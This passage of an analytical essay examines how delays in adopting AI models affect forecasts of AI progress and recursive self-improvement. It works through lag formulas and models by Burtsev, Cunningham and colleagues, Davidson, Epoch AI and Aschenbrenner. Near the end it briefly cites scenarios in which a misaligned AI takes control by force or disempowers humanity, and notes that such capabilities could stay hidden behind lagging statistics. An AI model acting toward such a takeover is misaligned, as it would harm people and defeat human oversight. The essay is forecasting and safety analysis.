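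To decide what to do, a lab needs to know c more than it needs to know whether the shortfall is a delay or a lack of ability. If 12 weeks of setup would save a team two years of work, the setup is worthwhile either way.

A better setup can also solve the same problem as a better model. For example, context resets kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stopping early, and switching to Opus 4.5 mostly solved that problem too. It therefore makes little sense to split such a shortfall into a share due to delay and a share due to missing ability.

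### Observations that would tell them apart

If uplift keeps growing while a lab's staff have only the old model, as in the frozen-model test, the growth comes from adoption, which favours the delay explanation. If uplift jumps on the day a new model arrives, while the harness and permissions stay the same, that favours the explanation that the old model was missing abilities.

Most releases would probably show both patterns. If a team's uplift rises from 1.5x to 1.8x in the first week with a new model, then to 2x over the next ten weeks, three-fifths of the rise came with the model and two-fifths came later, as people adapted. The early jump may still come partly from earlier adoption, because the new model can use tests and permissions that staff set up for the old one.

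The lab would have to measure output, because people often use a new model more just to try it out. Even if Willison is right that access to GPT-6 Astra drove the late-July rise in OpenAI's spending per researcher, OpenAI has not shown that research output jumped along with use. By contrast, Claude Code's longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users' habits were changing too.

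A lab can also test several models on the same past decisions. Anthropic did this with sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed different Claude models only the work from before the detour, to see how well they could steer the research. Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Opus 4.6 scored 55% and Opus 4.7 scored 59%. Because all three models started from the same material, better habits among staff can't explain the rise. But Anthropic chose moments when a person had gone wrong, so the scores don't show that Claude generally has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

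Retesting an old model later would check for delay more directly. In a year, Kirgis and colleagues could give Opus 4.8 the same two questions with the best harness then available, and block its access to the published papers. If the original authors accepted the results, the model already had the ability in 2026 and people had not yet learned to use it. If Opus 4.8 failed again while a newer model succeeded with a simple harness, the old model probably lacked the ability.

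A lab could test Patel's comparison with new hires by giving an agent and a newly hired researcher the same documents, access and kinds of task for two months. Each time a colleague helped either of them, the lab would record whether the colleague supplied information, granted access or corrected a judgement. If the agent mostly needed information and access, the lab could remove much of the delay by providing both in advance. If the new researcher needed fewer corrections as the weeks passed but the agent kept needing as many as at the start, the agent would lack the ability to learn on the job.

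## What do forecasts of AI progress assume about the delay, and how much does it matter?

Forecasters often give a date for some level of AI capability but say much less about how long people will take to adopt it. Leaving out this delay may do little harm if it is constant and doesn't affect how fast AI improves. The delay matters more when AI helps build better AI, because slow adoption then also delays the next model.

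### The arithmetic of a lag

Let C(t) be the measured capability of the best model at time t, and suppose people get the benefit of each advance L months later. Their realised ability is then

R(t) = C(t − L)

If the delay L is constant, R follows the same curve as C, L months later. When C doubles every four months, so does R, and progress looks equally fast to the people using the models. The ratio of C to R is larger when progress is faster. If C doubles every D months, C is 2^(L/D) times as high as R.

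| Lag | Gap if capability doubles every 4 months | Gap if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 6 months | 2.8x | 1.8x |
| 12 months | 8x | 3.3x |
| 24 months | 64x | 10.8x |

The same lag therefore leaves more capability unused when models improve faster. If capability is measured as a time horizon, an eightfold gap means that people give agents two-hour tasks when the agents could handle 16-hour ones. Longer tasks would speed up research only as far as the other steps allow, so the gap doesn't mean that research runs at an eighth of its possible speed.

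People also take up a model gradually. Suppose they close a fixed share of the remaining gap between R and C each month, at a rate that makes the average lag, L, six months. If C doubles every D months, it is then 1 + 0.693·L/D times R. With a four-month doubling time, that is about 2x, compared with 2.8x when everyone waits exactly six months. The ratio is smaller because people use some of the newest abilities immediately, but R still grows as fast as C.

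If the lag itself changes, R grows at a different rate. Its growth rate is that of C multiplied by

1 − dL/dt

where dL/dt is the number of months the lag gains or loses per month. If the lag shrinks from 12 months to 6 over a year, dL/dt is −0.5 and R grows 1.5 times as fast as C. Users catch up on 18 months of advances in 12, so their ability rises about 23-fold, when a constant lag would have given them eightfold. If the lag lengthens from 6 months to 12, their ability rises only 2.8-fold. And if the lag grows by a month every month, R stops rising, however fast the models improve.

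A shrinking lag gives a temporary boost, because a lag can't fall below zero. A company that eliminates a 12-month lag gets one extra year of advances, then returns to growing at the same rate as C.

### When slow adoption slows the next model

The formula treats C as if it were independent of R. In a frontier lab, staff use today's model to build the next one, so C depends on how much of the current model's ability they have put to use. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this loop. He measures capability by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks, and writes the pace of progress as

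dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ, where Φ depends on x(t − τ)

Here x is capability, r is the baseline pace of research, f(x) shrinks as the remaining improvements get harder to find, and e^Φ is the boost from AI. That boost depends on how capable AI was τ years ago, because each gain takes time to return as faster research. Four quantities describe the loop at any moment:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | How much one more unit of capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way |
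| χ | The fraction of that gain that survives the research pipeline, between 0 and 1 |
| σ | How quickly research gets harder as capability rises |
| τ | The feedback delay, in years |

Burtsev combines three of them into a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R_AI = χa/σ

If R_AI is above 1, each small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If it is below 1, gains still help, but their effects fade.

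Adoption affects χ and τ. Agents' work lowers χ when it fails its tests, waits for a reviewer or can't run safely. Burtsev points out that a lab with many people in the loop can have a high χ if they evaluate and integrate AI's work efficiently, and that a very autonomous system can have a low one. In one of his scenarios, a is 3, σ starts at 2 and χ starts at 0.5, so R_AI starts at 0.75. If the lab raised χ above two-thirds, perhaps by clearing its review queue, R_AI would pass 1 without any improvement in the model.

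The delay does not appear in R_AI, so a slow lab can cross the threshold as easily as a fast one. It does limit how quickly gains then build up. When research is very fast, each gain is R_AI times as large as the one that caused it, one delay earlier. After t years the original gain has grown by a factor of R_AI^(t/τ), which is a growth rate of

ln(R_AI)/τ

Extra computing power or staff cannot push the rate above this limit unless they also change R_AI or the delay. With R_AI = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the limit is 0.81 a year, so an extra gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. With a delay of one year, the limit is 0.41 a year, and the gain can grow at most 1.5-fold in a year.

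The delay matters much less at lower speeds. The table shows solutions to Burtsev's equation for R_AI = 1.5 at three speeds, where speed is the annual growth in capability multiplied by σ.

| Speed of research | Growth rate, delay of 0.5 years | Growth rate, delay of 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.083 a year (where Burtsev's scenarios start) | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| 1 a year | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 0.81 | 0.41 |

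Halving the delay raises the growth rate by about 6% at the starting speed and doubles it at unlimited speed. A lab whose research is still slow should therefore focus more on χ, while one whose research is already much faster gains more from shortening its cycle.

Burtsev assumes a delay of half a year in his main scenarios, which he describes as a "plausible interval". He assumes 0.3 years for secretive labs with rapid internal cycles and 1 year for rival blocs that are slow to copy each other. He has not directly measured a or χ either. Only part of the delay is an adoption lag, because it includes the time to train and test a successor as well as the time staff take to adopt it.

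In his scenarios, other assumptions matter more than the delay. The rival blocs have the longest delay but reach AGI after 9.0 years, sooner than the secretive labs at 10.4 years, because he also assumes that the blocs put in 20% more research effort and learn more from each other. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar threshold in a form that is easier to compare with data. They ask when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or training compute. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

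(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the first number as 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They use 6.5 for the third, the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises about 2.7-fold. The second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more point of capability has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this test adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

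Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the middle number, so they estimate it roughly from the period since coding agents appeared. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' speed. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They expect the true figure to be even lower, because the 4x is probably an overestimate. With Redwood Research's guess of 1.55x, it would be under 3%.

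Adoption affects this estimate through the 4x. Staff reported that number based on work they did with the tools and habits they had at the time. If they had not yet got the model's full benefit, the model was worth more than 9% per point. If the full benefit was 6x, for example, the value per point would be about 12%. For it to reach 15%, the full benefit would have to be about 9.4x.

The 9% could instead be too high. Between February 2025 and spring 2026, people learned to delegate and labs built harnesses, so some of the 4x came from adoption rather than from 16 points of capability. The estimate also combines the 4x uplift, which is for Claude Mythos Preview, with a different model's score.

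The threshold concerns all research effort, and staff time is only part of that, so even an accurate 4x for staff time would overstate the overall effect. A lab with a long review queue would gain less from each point of capability.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would roughly double the return to research and cut the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening.

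Their model has no feedback delay, so a more capable AI system raises research effort immediately. The threshold therefore shows whether progress would speed up but not how soon. They do distinguish tasks that AI could automate from tasks that a lab has automated, and note that people could keep doing the work because of "slow diffusion or regulation".

Customers' adoption also matters if the model includes revenue. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better. Slow adoption by customers weakens this loop even if the lab's own staff adopt every model immediately. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even minor frictions in deployment would slow the growth of revenue and therefore of computing power.

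### Forecasts that leave the delay out

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, published Tom Davidson's model of AI "takeoff". Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. In the model, effective compute in the largest training run grows through higher spending, better chips and better algorithms, and AI speeds up progress on chips and algorithms as it automates more work. The median estimate is 2.9 years for the whole economy and 4.3 years for research on software and hardware. A later *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years.

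Davidson's model has no delay term, and he lists among its limitations that it "ignores lags between developing and deploying AIs". But his definition of an automatable task allows for some delay. AI must be able to "readily" automate the task, meaning that doing so would be profitable and organisations could adapt their workflows within a year if they made this a priority. An organisation could therefore still need a year to adapt when the model counts a task as automatable.

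He allowed for delays by adjusting the results by eye. The table shows the effect for research on software and hardware.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter than this | Model's result | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 50% | 4.3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 9.6 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 14.6 years | 25 years |

The same adjustment covered sudden leaps in capability, which would shorten a takeoff, so we can't tell the size of the delay from the table. One would expect lags to show in the longer times at the bottom.

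In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about the model, Davidson expects the share of tasks AI can do in the wider economy to go from 20% to 100% in about three years, but expects actual deployment to take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95%. Users would take about ten years to absorb three years of advances, so by the lag formula the lag would grow by about seven years and realised ability would rise at roughly 0.3 times the pace of capability.

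He expects almost no such gap in AI research because regulation applies less there, labs have strong reasons to use AI in their own work, and researchers know the tasks well. These arguments are reasonable, but he made them in 2023, before Anthropic's review queue and OpenAI's pauses, and had no data on how quickly labs adopt agents.

The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* also list the missing lag as a limitation, and their simpler numbers allow a rough estimate of its effect. Effective compute has to grow by about 3.5 factors of ten. With AI's help, it grows by 1.3 factors of ten a year, so the growth takes 2.7 years. If AI did not speed up research on chips and algorithms, the rate would be about 0.8. With a one-year delay before researchers start benefiting from AI, effective compute grows by 0.8 in the first year and by 1.3 a year after that.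 The growth then takes 3.1 years, less than five months longer than without the delay.

In general, a lag of L adds

L × (1 − slow rate/fast rate)

The lag sets progress back by less than its own length because people go on making progress without AI in the meantime. When AI speeds up progress only slightly, the setback is small. When it makes progress ten times as fast, a one-year lag sets progress back by almost 11 months. This simple calculation leaves out the feedback in Burtsev's model, where every later cycle also has a delay.

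*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, expresses AI's contribution as a multiplier on the pace of algorithmic progress. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, so it describes the speedup a lab actually achieves. An adoption lag would therefore lower the multiplier, and to learn how much delay the forecasters allowed for, a reader has to ask why they didn't choose a higher one.

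Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), simulates how investment in AI leads to automation, growth and further investment. Compute for training and running models determines what share of tasks AI can automate. The model includes adjustment costs, which make chips, factories and other capital more expensive to add the faster they are added. These costs slow the building of data centres, but they are separate from the time a team needs to trust an agent or reorganise its reviews.

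Epoch AI lists several delays that *GATE* leaves out. When AI takes over a worker's task, the user of the model can assume either that the worker moves smoothly to another task or that the worker leaves the labour force for good. Neither extreme includes time for retraining, job searches or moving house. The model also omits regulations that protect some occupations. Epoch AI hopes to add some of these in later versions and says that leaving out retraining could cause the model to miss temporary unemployment.

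A forecaster who ignores adoption lags can still be right about when a capability arrives, because slow adoption outside the lab hardly affects model training in the short run. The omission matters more for predictions of economic growth or of how much AI speeds up research, since both depend on how much people use AI.

### Stored gains and a sudden jump

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a long delay might make the eventual change more abrupt. Today's models need a lot of tedious work before a company can use them well, which leaves much of their value unused. A later system that could join a company like a remote colleague would need little of that work. If it arrives before earlier models are fully integrated, companies may get the gains of several generations at once.

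The lag formula shows how large such a jump could be. Suppose the lag is 12 months, capability doubles every four months, and a new system cuts the lag to one month over three months. In that time, users absorb 14 months of advances, and their realised ability rises about 11-fold, compared with 1.7-fold if the lag had stayed constant.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* describes the same mechanism. If more advanced AI takes less time to adopt, its impact will grow faster than its capability. In his extreme case, regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, takes control by force.

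The argument is stronger for ordinary companies than for labs. A food company with a two-year lag has a lot of unused capability to catch up on. If Davidson is right that labs use AI in research almost as soon as it can do the work, labs have little unused capability.

A lab's jump would also start from a lower point. While staff are slow to use current models, they build the next ones with less help, so those models arrive later or are weaker. When the lag disappears, the lab gets the full benefit of the models it has, but those are weaker than the ones it would have had if it had adopted AI sooner.

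To cause a large jump in the pace of research, the new system would also have to ease bottlenecks such as a shortage of chips, for example by choosing better experiments.

Anthropic has dropped some prompts and harness parts for its newer models, which supports the premise that later systems need less setup. But if people keep building new harnesses for harder tasks, the lag will shrink for old tasks and return for new ones, and the gains will come in smaller steps.

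### What a delay buys

Many people who worry about advanced AI would welcome a delay. Davidson argues that a faster takeoff gives society less time to notice clear evidence of danger, and gives researchers less time to study systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It also gives rivals less time to catch up, so a single company or country is more likely to gain a decisive lead. Cunningham and colleagues add that laws and regulators might lag behind rapidly improving AI, and that workers might find a rapid transition harder than a slow one.

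The effect of a delay depends on where it occurs. A constant lag in the wider economy gives workers and regulators more time before AI affects them, but the models keep improving at nearly the same rate. A lag inside a lab slows that improvement. In Davidson's simple arithmetic, a lag of fixed length postpones the lab's progress, but progress can eventually become as fast as it would have been without the lag. In Burtsev's model, however, the longer the delay, the lower the maximum rate at which gains build up.

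Slow adoption in the wider economy can also hide dangerous AI capabilities. Davidson calls economic statistics "lagging indicators of AI capabilities" and warns that they may not change until long after dangerous abilities appear. In his 2023 post, he estimated about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when some AI could already disempower humanity. In that case, a government that waited for growth or unemployment figures to change would have lost its time to prepare.

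Slow adoption inside the labs also involves a trade-off. Davidson found that, with the difficulty of building AGI held fixed, making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years, because weaker AI had done less to speed up research beforehand. He varied how hard the last stages of automation are, not how quickly labs adopt AI, but the same reasoning applies to adoption. A lab that makes poor use of its early models will probably reach AGI later. If it then suddenly learns to use them well, it may have less time between AI that is useful and AI that can do the whole job. Safety researchers would have the most relevant systems to study during that period.
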